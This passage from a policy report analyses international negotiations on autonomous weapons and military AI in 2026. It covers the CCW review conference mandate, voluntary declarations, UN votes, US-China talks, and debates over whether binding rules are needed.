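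The loss of "reliability" matters most to an assessor, because reliability is what trials measure. The December draft had not used the word, and supporters seem to have got it and the related terms added during 2026. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation had wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat. The chair acknowledged that some states did not regard terms in this part of the text as agreed language in humanitarian law. American officials are unlikely to have objected to the concept itself, since NSPM-11 had defined reliability three months earlier and ordered test methods for it, but they may have been unwilling to answer to other states for it.

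If Human Rights Watch is right about design and development, the 2026 report is narrower on this point than the principle on risk that states accepted in 2019. Most of the useful choices an assessor can make, such as fitting a thermal camera, come at the design stage.

France and the United States took opposite sides on how fast to move towards a treaty, but both said the review of modified weapons needed more work. The review of software updates may therefore be the most promising subject for the next round. France also listed the technical details of testing, limits on a weapon's ability to change its mission parameters, and accountability in practice as unresolved.

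### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the conference, proposed 30 days over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

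Counts of the supporters differ because they use different criteria. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the convention. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, which the legal news service Jurist describes as states "supporting or open to" a binding instrument. On either count, a majority wanted a stronger outcome than the conference produced.

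The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal by objecting. According to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, Russia also held up the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

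In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the mandate's wording changed. Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on diplomats' accounts of closed meetings.

| Time | Task proposed for the experts |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
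| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The meeting ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will not decide whether the instrument will be binding until it has been drafted.

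The consensus rule favours the states least concerned about the talks failing. If the conference had agreed on nothing, the experts' group would have had no new mandate and armies could have carried on as before. Russia could accept that, but supporters of a treaty had spent years on the text and feared losing it, so they made most of the concessions.

Russia didn't get everything it wanted. In September its delegation had asked for a group that would "remain a forum for discussions", but the new group must produce a text. The result is closer to what the United States had requested, a multi-year mandate with more sessions and with subgroups on legal and technical issues. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

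Supporters of a treaty could pursue it in another forum. The General Assembly decides by majority vote, and states have made treaties outside the UN system before, such as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets parties propose new protocols. South Africa wants a treaty too, but warned against moving the talks because rival forums might deepen the divisions. Japan and South Korea also want to keep the major powers in the talks. A treaty without those powers could still influence what smaller armies buy and what suppliers build, but it would not bind the states with the most advanced systems.

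### Declarations that bind nobody

Decision-support systems and nuclear command fall mostly outside the CCW talks, so states have dealt with them through voluntary declarations.

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. It covers all military AI, including software that only gives advice. Under the declaration, states should define the uses of each system, test it for those uses throughout its life, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version of November 2023 left this out.

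The Political Declaration gives a better list of what a risk assessment should contain than the CCW report does. But no one checks whether states follow the declaration, and Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that the United States has suspended its work on it.

The Netherlands started the other main series, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the declaration of the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the declaration of the second, held in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

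At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the United States and China declined. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* lists Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* includes Israel and Russia among the states that refused, but Just Security reports that the organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

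The A Coruña document was meant to turn the earlier principles into practice. The drop in signatures may mean that states find practical commitments harder to accept than principles, though the change of government in Washington probably explains part of it. Kenya plans to host a fourth summit in April 2027.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The table shows three votes on military AI in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament.

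| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Military AI in general | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| November 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| October 2026 | Negotiations on autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The United States voted against all three resolutions, although it had supported a similar one on military AI in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation feared "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. But the text it objected to was modest, and its main practical step was a three-day meeting to exchange views.

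The resolution on nuclear command encourages states to jointly study the dangers of AI in these systems and calls on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of nuclear weapons. The United States has itself promised human control, so its vote probably reflects its dislike of UN oversight. The 44 abstentions show that this subject divides states more than military AI in general does.

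In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by Austria, that asked the CCW's parties only to work towards completing the experts' set of elements, "with a view to future negotiations". The October 2026 resolution called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The 163 votes in favour do not necessarily show support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be non-binding. Three weeks later, two of the five opponents kept the word "negotiate" out of the CCW's mandate.

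The meeting set up by the 2025 resolution on military AI took place in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that experts described targeting software such as Maven and systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Participants considered responses ranging from banning AI in targeting to sharing information. The United States did not attend. Russia attended but opposed any binding measure, and China supported a new UN process. According to Just Security, most states wanted a permanent forum, and several suggested it focus on specific topics such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

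### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China also hold direct talks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement does not cover warning software that might mislead the person making that decision.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

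The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

An unwritten promise can still influence what officials ask of their engineers, but neither side can easily hold the other to it. Bessent's wording is also loose, since an officer who approves 99 of every 100 proposals is "involved" however little he checks. The incident channel may prove more useful. If the example munition strayed over a border, a quick admission that its navigation had failed could stop the other side from treating it as an attack. For that to work, the army's engineers would have to explain the fault within hours.

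### Whether existing law is enough

Russia makes the plainest case against new rules. In September 2026, its delegation argued that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. It saw no convincing reason for extra restrictions and said states should choose their own methods of human control.

Much of this is right. Several of the experts' prohibitions only repeat existing law, and a new treaty that did only that would add little.

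Austria replies that without common rules there will be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that undermine the law. One state's lawyers might accept a munition that hits a lorry by mistake in one attack out of 100, while another's might insist on one in 1,000, and existing law sets no maximum error rate.

This is a good argument for common standards of testing and review, but a weaker one for a protocol based on the September report, which also contains no error rate and postpones the review of updates. Supporters of a treaty would have to restore much of what the experts removed.

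Russia claims that autonomous weapons reduce harm. Trials could check this by comparing an autonomous munition with human gunners against the same targets. A state that relies on this claim has good reason to want the text to cover evidence of reliability.

### Whether rivals would cheat

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma" at the A Coruña summit. According to BTW Media, he meant that states support responsible AI in theory but fear a disadvantage if their adversaries don't follow the same rules. His own government signed the declaration. Software is also hard to inspect, and Turkey made the problem harder by insisting that the experts' report not require any state to share source code or training data.

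The fear is reasonable for some rules, such as a requirement that an operator approve every attack by radio, which would put an army that obeyed it at a disadvantage under heavy jamming. It is less reasonable for most of what the experts drafted on testing, training and legal review, because an army benefits from weapons that hit the right targets whatever its enemy does. Capacity quotes a comment to Reuters that the speed at which Russia and China are moving makes work on responsible use more urgent, as well as work on AI itself.

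This reply doesn't always hold, because tests take time. An army that needs a weapon next month may see even a useful test as a disadvantage, particularly if it thinks its rival has skipped the same test.

### Whether talks can keep up with practice

The political scientist Michael Horowitz helped run American policy on autonomous weapons before writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. He warned in February 2026 that negotiations risk becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities", in a passage Hiebert quotes. Diplomats stress risks and limits while armies are putting AI to use.

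The talks are moving more slowly than the military adoption of AI. Experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met for thirty days in three years, and their new mandate runs until the end of 2028. The Pentagon wants troops to have new commercial models within 30 days of release. The talks are also narrow in scope. The CCW has spent a decade on weapons that choose their own targets, while much of the AI used in the war against Iran helped people choose targets.

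Campaigners answer that the slow pace of the talks is a reason to hurry. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the experts' draft or something stronger, to avoid undoing twelve years of work. Much of the delay also comes from the consensus rule and the states that now use it to postpone binding limits, so it would be odd to let those states cite the delay as proof that talks don't work.

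A treaty can avoid going out of date by regulating what a weapon does instead of how its software works. The experts tried this by defining autonomous weapons by their capability. Limits on area, duration and number of attacks should make as much sense for a 2030 classifier as for today's. Detailed test methods would go out of date much faster, so they are better suited to regular technical meetings than to a protocol. The American delegation proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. These exchanges could serve as such meetings even without a treaty, if armies share their test methods as well as their principles.

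### Whom limits would favour

Governments seldom argue openly that a rule would help their rivals, but the concern is evident in their positions. India told the preparatory meeting that states "inhabit different security realities". Russia has described REAIM as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on others. The Trump administration wants "global dominance" in AI, and a state that expects to lead has more to lose from a limit than one that doesn't.

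This argument is strongest for states that are short of soldiers. An invaded country might use thousands of autonomous munitions to hold a front where it doesn't have enough troops. A cap on the number of attacks would hurt that country more than it would hurt an invader with a large army. This doesn't prove that the cap is a bad rule, but the defender would be right to ask for a different design, such as a limit on where the munitions may search instead of how many it may launch.

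The argument is less convincing as an objection to all binding rules. The United States and Russia both oppose them, and the same rules can't put each at a disadvantage to the other. Rules could weaken both relative to less powerful states, or both might simply value freedom of action. Having no rules also favours states that can afford to build these weapons over states that can only be their targets. Who gains or loses depends on the particular rule. Negotiators can't judge that until governments say which limits would hurt them and why, but in November they argued instead over whether to use the word "negotiate".
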